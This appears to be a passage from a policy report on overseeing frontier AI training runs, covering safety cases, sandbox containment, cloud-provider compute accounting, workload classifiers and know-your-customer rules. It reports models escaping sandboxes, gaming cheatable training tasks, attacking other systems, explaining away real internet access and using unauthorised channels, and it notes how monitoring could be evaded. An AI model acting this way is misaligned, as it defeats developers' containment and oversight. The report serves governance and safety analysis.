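A developer could pass every check in the table and still be training a model that constantly looks for a way out of its environment. OpenAI's proposed answer is a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments in the past, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested applying them to the development of AI as well as its release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

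According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the developer would have to show evidence that training does not reward cheating, that the sandbox and surrounding systems can contain the model, and that monitors will notice if containment fails. It would test the sandbox by having versions of the model saved during training try to break out. It would also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can overwrite them, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

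There is good evidence for checking whether training tasks allow cheating. In the July evaluations, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through unauthorised channels. Anthropic tested the connection more directly by training a model on 80 real tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in the spring, it found faults in more than 10% of them. In a safety case, the developer should therefore state how many tasks it checked, how many failed, and whether the model can safely give up on an impossible one.

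For the example run, the central claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet and that, if it does, staff will cut it off within an hour. The developer could draft the argument during pre-training, using break-out attempts by the model of 6 June, and update it in July with the finished pre-trained model. July is a better time to review containment than halfway through pre-training, because the finished model can be tested before it begins reinforcement learning. A three-day review would cost US$7.2 million if the whole cluster stood idle.

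OpenAI would have several senior managers judge the safety case, each with a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incidents. The veto is valuable because one doubter can stop a run, but they all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

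Outside evaluators have since gained a limited role. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards alongside the safety cases. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The decision to train appears to remain with OpenAI.

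The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not internal use or release, and it does not settle how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Common standards could come from a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

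The proposal also gives governments no part in the decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested international technical standards in September but did not intend them to become a licensing or approval system. OpenAI's latest proposal would have companies show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how this would be enforced or what role governments would have.

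A legislature can fill part of this gap now by requiring the developer to finish a safety case before reinforcement learning starts, name the managers who approved it and let inspectors read it on site. The authority could stop the run if the developer failed one of the checks in the table, such as a timed shutdown, which inspectors can carry out without deciding whether the model shares human values. It would not have to approve the safety case, which few officials are yet equipped to judge.

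### The proposed containment amendment

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment requirements to the federal AI bill after the Hugging Face breach. He was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. It is unclear whether the committee ever took up his language. The bill had not become law by November, so the amendment placed no legal duty on developers at that point.

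If the effort resumes, the text should cover evaluations as well as training. A clause limited to training runs would not have covered the July breach or the incidents Anthropic reported. The text should also apply to a developer's contractors, since Anthropic's models got out of another organisation's environment.

### Whether isolation makes training less useful

Customers want models that can search the web, fill in forms and use other companies' software, and a model trained only in an isolated environment may be bad at all three. OpenAI reports that isolation has also caused significant costs and delays to its research. A company that isolates its models could fall behind competitors that do not, unless a common rule applies to all of them.

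The most practical way so far to keep a model inside its environment during training is to give it a copy of the internet. *После скандалов OpenAI попыталась запереть ИИ в оффлайн-среде без интернета* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models now learn to search, browse and use applications on a stored copy, with no live connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls frontier training without live internet access the responsible approach at present. OpenAI does this at its own expense, which is decent evidence that useful training can continue in isolation, but it has not published a comparison of models trained with and without a connection.

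Stored web pages go out of date, and a model cannot use them to practise making a real purchase or exchanging messages with a stranger. Developers can build simulated shops, mailboxes and company networks for this, but a model may then mistake the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models, which had been told their surroundings were simulated, explained away evidence that they had reached it. It now recommends telling a model what it must not do, such as access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The systems that supply the copies and simulations also need testing, because a model could escape through a flaw in one of them.

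Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had kept the model isolated until release, it would have discovered the problem only after the model reached customers.

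Graded access is therefore better than a permanent ban. A model could start with stored pages and simulations, then read a short list of live websites, and only later send messages or change anything on real systems. Each step would need a written exception, live monitoring and a new stop drill. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows that deliberate access can also go wrong, so the rules should reserve the last step for models that have finished training and passed their tests. The number of steps and the evidence needed to move between them are matters of judgement, and the agency should be able to change them without new legislation.

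## What a cloud provider can observe and verify

A cloud provider has staff and equipment around the cluster for the whole training run, whereas inspectors can test a developer's safeguards only on the day they visit. The provider also keeps records that the developer cannot easily change. These records are good evidence of how much computing the developer bought and weaker evidence of how the developer used it, but they show almost nothing about what the resulting model can do.

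### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues divide the work that a government could ask of providers into four roles. For the example run, each role could involve an act like these:

- As a securer, the provider updates the machines' built-in software before 3 May and isolates the developer's cluster from those of other customers.
- As a record keeper, it saves the logs of which chips the developer used and when.
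- As a verifier, it compares those logs with the compute figure and dates in the developer's notice.
- As an enforcer, it withholds access to the cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the authority.

Cloud providers already keep usage records to bill customers accurately, and they can already cut off those who do not pay, so Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible. They are less confident about security, because in 2024 the usual protections could stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts.

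A law can give providers only some of the four roles, or only part of a role. Checking for proof of notice is a yes-or-no task that a provider's staff can do, but judging whether a training run is dangerous is not. Heim and colleagues also recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement. An authority may order a provider to stop a run based on intelligence the provider has never seen, and a provider that finds a discrepancy may only need to ask the customer about it.

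### What the provider already knows

The provider learns about the example run in stages. When the developer opens an account, the provider collects the developer's name, billing address and bank details. It later sees the internet addresses from which the developer's staff log in. Customers can falsify some of this information, so identity checks need separate rules. The contract of 1 February specifies the type and number of chips, the network that links them and the rental dates. A customer can hardly lie about these, because it would then not get the hardware it needs.

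After the run starts, the billing system records how many hours the developer has each machine. Network equipment shows which machines can exchange data, how much they exchange, and how much enters or leaves the data centre. This helps the provider distinguish one large job from many small ones, since two machines with no connection between them cannot work on the same job at the same time. The provider also measures power use, partly to find faults.

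Some providers also collect coarse readings from the chips, such as how busy they are and how fast data moves through their memory. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that they often used such data to improve their services.

Chip readings are only as trustworthy as the software that collects them. Many customers rent machines that run under the provider's management software, but others rent "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones. For a bare-metal cluster, a rule should therefore rely on power meters and network equipment, which the provider still controls.

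### Estimating compute from the bill

Compute accounting means estimating how much calculation a customer has done. The simplest version needs only the bill. The example developer rents 50,000 H100s for 69 days, or about 83 million chip-hours. An hour has 3,600 seconds and each chip performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the most that the cluster could have done is:

83 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

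At the developer's planned utilisation of 40%, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The customer passed 10²⁶ if utilisation was above 33%, which is likely for a well-run training job but not certain.

The ceiling also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that Nvidia's older A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The H100 is also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the ceiling for the same bill would be about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. A law should specify which format providers should assume.

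| What the provider knows | Estimate | Conclusion against a threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours only | At most 3 × 10²⁶, or 6 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers | A covered run is possible |
| Chip-hours and a measured utilisation of 40% (16-bit) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ for all the customer's work | The customer did enough computing, but perhaps in several runs |
| The same, with signs that all the chips worked on one training job | About 1.2 × 10²⁶ for one run | The run probably crossed the threshold |

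Billing records are more conclusive for smaller customers. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. At US$2 an hour, a customer that has spent less than about US$28 million on H100s cannot have completed a covered run on them. The provider can therefore rule out nearly all its customers without looking at their work, but it cannot tell whether they also rented chips elsewhere.

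The contract is even more useful than the bill because it exists before the run. On 1 February the provider can calculate that 83 million chip-hours could produce 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and can ask whether the customer plans a covered run. From the bills alone, the provider could tell until about 26 May, 23 days into the run, that any 16-bit training was still below the threshold. After that it could no longer rule out a covered run, but it would have no strong reason to think the customer had crossed the threshold until late June.

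*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers add up each customer's compute, check the total against billed chip-hours and report it to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. That may be often enough for an export audit, but not for a notification duty. A report covering January to June would reach the authority when the example run had at most 11 days left. A notification law should instead require the provider to act when a customer reserves more than a set number of chip-hours.

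### What the provider must ask the customer

The same 83 million chip-hours could pay for one model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four unrelated models of 3 × 10²⁵ each, or a chatbot that serves the public for 69 days. Before the rental begins, the provider should ask:

- Does the customer plan one training run or several, and will any job start from weights that another job produced?
- What number format and utilisation does it expect?
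- Will it use other computers for the same model, for example to generate training data?
- If it plans a covered run, when did it notify the authority?

The provider can check some of the developer's answers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its computers to serve users when all of them are training one model. A cloud provider might notice, because training needs tight connections between machines. It would have more trouble catching a customer that described linked jobs as unrelated, because it cannot tell from network records whether one job continued from another's weights. The developer should have to sign its answers, so that a false one is an offence even if the provider could not have spotted it.

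Even a developer's accurate report will not exactly match the number of operations the provider measures. If the developer repeats some calculations to save memory, and this adds 25% to the work, the chips will perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a run that it correctly reports as 1.2 × 10²⁶. The provider should expect such a gap and ask the developer to explain it before reporting it.

### Telling training from other work

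Workload classification means inferring from technical data what kind of job a customer is running. For a job the size of the example run, a provider can do much of this without artificial intelligence. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate for a long time, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet, whereas a popular chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. But some customers use large clusters to process documents in bulk or run scientific simulations, and those jobs are harder to distinguish from training by size and internet traffic alone.

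Number formats are also an unreliable way to distinguish training from inference, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers. The paper suggests watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory, which training requires, but estimates that this method could take up to three years to develop.

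Researchers have had good results with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise types of work from examples. Heim and colleagues cite one that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, in a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They think even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the experiment closest to a provider's situation, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine standard chip readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, mislabelling about 3% of other work as training and missing about 1% of training. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one type of data-centre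 chip and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it only on a consumer chip. A provider would therefore need to train its classifier on examples from its own hardware.

If the provider does not trust readings from the customer's software, it can attach a sensor outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training was recognizable mainly because the step that updates the weights briefly changes how the chip draws power.

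A provider could also record a customer's declared work and look for departures from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU that was supposed to be idle or running a finished model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded segments that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that rate held for separate monitors on 50,000 chips, staff would receive more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. The method also needs a complete record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the record, the alarm stayed on for nearly all of the chip's idle time.

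A power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run.

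At that rate, a building would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days by combining results over a whole day. All their data centres were simulated, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a real one. It also detects only the rhythm of training, and some lawful work has a similar rhythm. It cannot measure the size of the run either. Power use is generally a poor measure of size, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that in the worst case a power record could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity.

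These experiments make it likely that a provider can recognise ordinary training on hardware it knows well, but they were much smaller than the example run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the example model. Reinforcement learning is not listed among the main types of training in any of the three experiments on real chips. This gap matters because a model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, which may look like inference, and because the escapes of 2026 make this stage especially important to watch.

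Every classifier will sometimes raise a false alarm, which can expose a customer's lawful business to an investigation, and sometimes miss a training run, which leaves the authority unaware of a model it should know about. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a sensitive setting and providers to prefer one that rarely bothers their customers, so the authority should choose the setting. All the classifiers are less reliable when a customer tries to disguise its work.

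For these reasons, a provider should question the customer about a classifier's result before reporting them or shutting down their work. Heim and colleagues outline a suitable process. The provider lists the few types of cluster that could train a frontier model, collects examples of known work on each, and uses them to set its tests. It then checks the identity of any customer who wants such a cluster and asks what they will run. It compares the answer with the technical data and investigates if the result is unclear.

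### What remains hidden

The provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues explain that providers open these without permission only when they must do so to keep the cluster working or comply with the law. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), a study of energy use, notes that cloud operators have limited visibility into the algorithms their customers run.

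So the provider could confirm that the example cluster ran for 69 days without knowing whether the developer trained the model on novels or virus genomes. It cannot tell what the model can do, because a failed run and a breakthrough may use the same chips for the same time. It also cannot confirm that the tests planned for 6 June took place. The cluster's workload might change that day, but a test for hacking skills could look the same from outside as an ordinary check for software faults, and the power and network records would not show the score.

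An authority can solve this by sending its own inspectors to the developer, or by asking for a technical proof that reveals only the fact in question. It could also order providers to read their customers' files, but Heim and colleagues reject that level of access, and it would undo part of the security described earlier, in which the provider has no account that can read the weights.

### Proof without access to code or data

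Confidential computing, which can protect weights in a rented data centre, could also provide this kind of proof. The sealed part of the chip, known as a trusted execution environment, can issue a signed record of what happened inside it. A required test could work like this:

1. The authority approves a test program and publishes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
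2. The developer loads the program and the encrypted weights into the sealed part of the chip.
3. The chip runs the test and produces a record with the program's fingerprint, the weights' fingerprint and the score. It signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The provider or the authority checks the signature and both fingerprints without seeing the weights.

The authority would still have to check that the weights' fingerprint matches the model the developer is actually training. Otherwise the developer could submit a genuine record for a safer model. The signature proves that the test ran, but not that it was a good test.

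The amount of compute used is harder to prove because it accumulates over weeks and across thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a special processor beside each chip count the operations behind every intermediate result. The count would accompany the result as a "receipt". An auditor could follow the receipts from the finished weights back to their random starting values and add up all the compute, including any in linked jobs, which would answer the question the bill leaves open.

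The records would also have to cover imported data, since it may contain the results of earlier work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a log with a million separate sources would take up about 30 megabytes. The example site could send out a log of that size in about five hours, even under the SL4 limit on outbound data.

Receipts could also show that a developer used only approved training data, if every piece came from a dataset that an auditor had already examined. This would work better for a model trained on a few scientific databases than for one trained on 40 trillion tokens from the web.

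These methods are at different stages of development. The H100 already has a trusted execution environment, and cloud providers had begun to offer confidential computing by 2024. But Heim and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had fully validated its use for proving facts about AI tests and training. One published method for checking training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could carry their own compute meters, ideally read through the trusted execution environment. In 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reported that schemes relying on a chip's own counters need tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring software, neither of which existed yet.

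The H100's weakness against physical attacks matters even more for proof of compliance, because the provider has the chips in its own building. Signed records are therefore least reliable if the provider and developer cooperate to deceive the authority. A law written now should accept such records as supporting evidence, without depending on them, and pay for trials.

### Privacy and trade secrets

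Provider checks raise fewer privacy problems if they cover only very large customers. European data-protection law mainly protects people, and a customer with 83 million chip-hours is almost certainly a company. The threshold of 28 million chip-hours (or 14 million with 8-bit numbers) would exclude individuals, universities and most firms.

A provider's records reveal when a developer is training its next model and roughly how large it will be, which the developer would want to keep from competitors. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records themselves and report to the government only when they reasonably suspect a violation. That is sensible for chip readings and network traffic. For a covered run, however, the provider should also routinely send the authority a short statement of chips, dates and total chip-hours, because a check that begins only after suspicion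 would miss a plausible false notice.

More detailed monitoring can create a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the designs and weights of AI models, as well as text that users had typed. A probe that takes ten million readings a second might therefore give a thief another way to steal the secrets it was meant to help protect. A building-level meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less. If an authority needs finer measurements, the provider should process them on site, pass on only the result and delete the recordings soon after.

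### Conflicts of interest

At US$2 per chip-hour, the provider earns more than US$165 million from the example run, which gives it a reason to avoid questions that might jeopardize the sale. A law can reduce this incentive by requiring customers to keep paying for reserved chips while they lack proof of notice. The developer would then pay US$2.4 million for each day of delay, and the provider would lose no revenue.

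A stake in the developer creates a stronger conflict. Microsoft had close financial ties with OpenAI in 2024, as Amazon did with Anthropic, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships that January. Heim and colleagues warn that the two companies may then collude on false reports, because both profit if the model advances quickly. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. (A developer that owns its data centre has no separate provider to check it at all.)

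A provider that builds its own models could be tempted to use compliance records to learn a rival's plans, or to delay the rival's training run over a minor discrepancy. The staff who handle these records should therefore not work for the provider's AI business, and the authority should decide any dispute about access within a day or two.

If a provider has invested in its customer or competes with it, an independent auditor should recalculate the customer's compute use from the original logs. Heim and colleagues also recommend spot checks and a register of chip sales. The authority could use the register to compare the number of chips a provider has bought with the number it reports, and ask about any missing chips.

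### The provider's evidence for each duty

The developer's extension of 11 June would take another 35 days on the cluster, or about 42 million chip-hours, so the provider would know of it as soon as the developer requested the extra time. The provider's records contain less evidence about other duties.

| Developer's duty | Evidence the provider can supply | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority before the run | Contract date, chips reserved and the most compute they allow | Whether the customer plans one covered run or other work |
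| Report compute accurately | Chip-hours, measured utilisation and traffic between machines | Compute used elsewhere; links between separate jobs |
| Update the notice | Requests for more chips or time | Changes that need no extra hardware, such as surprising test results |
| Meet the required security level | Site certificate, entry logs and settings of the outbound limit | The developer's staff vetting, its code and any copies held elsewhere |
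| Keep the model inside its environment | Network settings and a log of outside connections | What the model is trying to do |
| Be able to stop the run | A timed test of the provider's own switch | Whether the developer's staff will decide quickly enough |
| Report incidents | Time, size and destination of unexpected traffic | Whether a person or the model caused it |
| Carry out required tests | At most, a change in activity on the planned date; perhaps signed records in future | The content and result of the test |
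| Follow any limits on training data | None at present; perhaps signed records in future | Which data the developer used |

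## Customer identification and reporting duties for cloud providers

Billing records and contract dates help an authority only if the provider knows who its customer is. A developer trying to avoid giving notice could rent chips through a newly formed company, or split the order among several. Money launderers do much the same with bank accounts, so governments impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who each customer is, who owns it and whether its business makes sense.

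In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out AI chips. Providers would keep records on customers that rented enough computing power for frontier development, and would report high-risk ones to the US government. Egan and Heim wanted officials to have early warning of sudden advances in AI. They also thought controls on renting chips could be more precise than controls on selling them, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut it off at any time, while an exporter can't easily recall a chip. The compute threshold would change over time so that the rules didn't burden developers far from the frontier.

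### The procedure from sign-up to suspension

No US law in force requires the whole procedure for frontier training, but earlier drafts contain most of its parts. Suppose the example developer approaches a provider it has never dealt with.

The provider starts by identifying the customer. It can use the list of details in a 2024 Commerce Department proposal, as given in Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024): name and nationality, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses used to access the account. The provider also needs the names of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. If a holding company owns the developer and a foreign fund owns 60% of the holding company, the provider has to find out who controls the fund. It can check the answers against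 company registers and the bank account that pays the bill. If someone the customer never mentioned pays for a run like the example, which costs about US$167 million, the provider has good reason to ask more questions.

The provider then assesses the risk the customer poses. A month-old company with no researchers that wants 50,000 chips needs a closer look than an established laboratory does, although being new is not itself a violation. The provider should also ask whether the customer will resell the computing power or train a model for somebody else. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to treat training on behalf of companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries as a warning sign. According to Mondaq, BIS was concerned that such models might be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

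The provider then has to watch for orders large enough to reach the threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes at least 14 million chip-hours, even with 8-bit numbers, so the provider should ask for proof of notice when an order is that large. It should add up orders by owner, not by account, because otherwise seven sister companies could each rent just under 12 million chip-hours and together obtain the whole example cluster. It should repeat the checks when the customer has a new owner or, as on 11 June, asks for more time.

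The authority may need records of a customer's identity and chip-hours for several years, because a developer may resume training from old weights two years later, and the earlier compute still counts toward the model's total. Keeping every login time that long seems unnecessary.

Providers should report to the office that receives the developer's notice. For each covered rental, the provider would send the routine statement of chips, dates and chip-hours described earlier. It would send a separate report if the customer could not explain a discrepancy. But if the provider suspects a false identity, it should report without warning the customer, who might copy the weights elsewhere and disappear if warned.

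A provider can refuse a customer much more easily before a training run than during one. If it cannot establish who the customer is, or gets no proof of notice, it should not hand over the cluster on 3 May. Once training starts, a mistaken suspension costs the developer US$2.4 million a day, so the provider should need an order from the authority to suspend a run, except in an emergency, such as a model escaping its environment. The authority should also be able to warn other providers about a customer that has lost access, and the customer needs a quick way to challenge the warning.

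### Two drafts from 2024

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers, aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) traces the customer checks to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI provisions to President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

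Every American provider would have needed a written customer identification programme and would have had to report to BIS on how it worked. The proposal covered any service on which customers could run software they chose. As DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) notes, this included machines reserved for one client, the kind of service the example developer uses. Providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers, and could have worked only with those that made equivalent checks. Providers would have had up to a year to set up the programme.

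The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have applied to a foreign student renting one server as well as to a foreign AI company. Providers would not have had to verify accounts held by Americans unless a foreign owner joined or the account was resold to a foreigner. Providers and resellers would also have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. That test would have been hard to apply because a provider can see how many chips a customer uses but not what the model can do.

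BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule. The reports on AI training lost their main legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The customer checks were based on a separate order he signed in 2021, so a later administration might still be able to revive them.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to what Egan and Heim had in mind. Its provisions on computing clusters covered American and foreign customers alike, but only those using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator of the cluster would have had to:

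- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing power for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each later use on that scale
- keep records of its actions for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

Developers, for their part, would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down and undergo yearly audits.

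The operator would not have sent routine reports to anyone, so the attorney general would have needed some other reason to ask. The bill also defined a computing cluster using the same speed threshold as the federal reporting proposal. The example's 50,000 H100s fall just short of that threshold, even when calculating with 8-bit numbers, so the provider would have had to check the developer only if it had about 550 more H100s on the same network.

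The rule BIS issued in November 2026 is the only one of the three designs in force, and it has a different purpose from either draft.

| | Commerce proposal (January 2024) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | BIS rule (in force since 19 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Stop foreign hackers using American servers | Reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models | Stop companies tied to listed countries renting restricted chips |
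| Who makes the checks | American providers and their foreign resellers | Operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Chip suppliers and data centres outside the United States |
| Customers of concern | Foreign customers of any size | Anyone using enough compute to train a covered model | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country |
| What officials receive | Reports on customer checks and on foreign training of large models | Records on request | Licence applications and some reports |
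| Effect on the example run | None if the developer and its owners are American | None if the cluster has only the 50,000 rented chips | None, because the data centre is in Ohio |

### The BIS rule of November 2026

From 2022, US export controls increasingly kept advanced AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia and countries such as Malaysia rose in the ranking of chip importers. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* cites Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China and renting them to Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS had addressed part of the problem in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which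 made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a licence condition for certain chips sold to China.

The November rule, which also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, addresses renting in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect while still open to public comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

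**This rule governs who may use American chips, but it does not require anyone to notify a government of a frontier training run.** An American developer with no customers in the listed countries could train the largest model yet without coming under the new data-centre control.

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies tied to the listed countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

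989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long. This avoids the ambiguity in the American cluster thresholds, which did not specify a number format. Each H100 counts for 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would pass it.

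The total counts only the computing power provided to covered companies, whatever the size of the site. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the trigger. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) indicates that BIS adds up all covered companies' access, so the same site would exceed the trigger if ten of them rented 100 H100s each.

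Linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and explains that a digital link is enough. An operator that rented Chinese companies 400 H100s located in Norway and 400 located in Japan would pass the trigger if it ran the sites as a single pool, but apparently not if the sites were truly separate. The same gap would let one Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them passing the trigger.

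#### Which companies count

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing is covered even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

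The required customer checks go beyond the headquarters test by establishing whether anyone located or headquartered in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS wanted to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the checks as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a company in Dubai and can appoint its chief executive, the operator must find that out, but it is unclear whether the headquarters test covers the company.

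The licence duty also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble extends it to a customer from an unlisted country that trains AI models for a covered company or provides models to one. Under that wording, a French company that rented 800 H100s in Norway and sold the resulting model to a Chinese bank could bring the data centre under the rule. The operator would therefore have to ask who its customers' own customers are.

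#### What happens when a data centre will not answer

American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but its operator needs chips from suppliers subject to American law. The rule therefore requires a supplier, before shipping, to obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its customers to show BIS that the supplier had no "knowledge" of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not finding out for certain.

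If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. A drafter could apply the same presumption to frontier training. A customer that reserved 83 million chip-hours and declined to explain them would be presumed to be planning a covered run until it showed otherwise.

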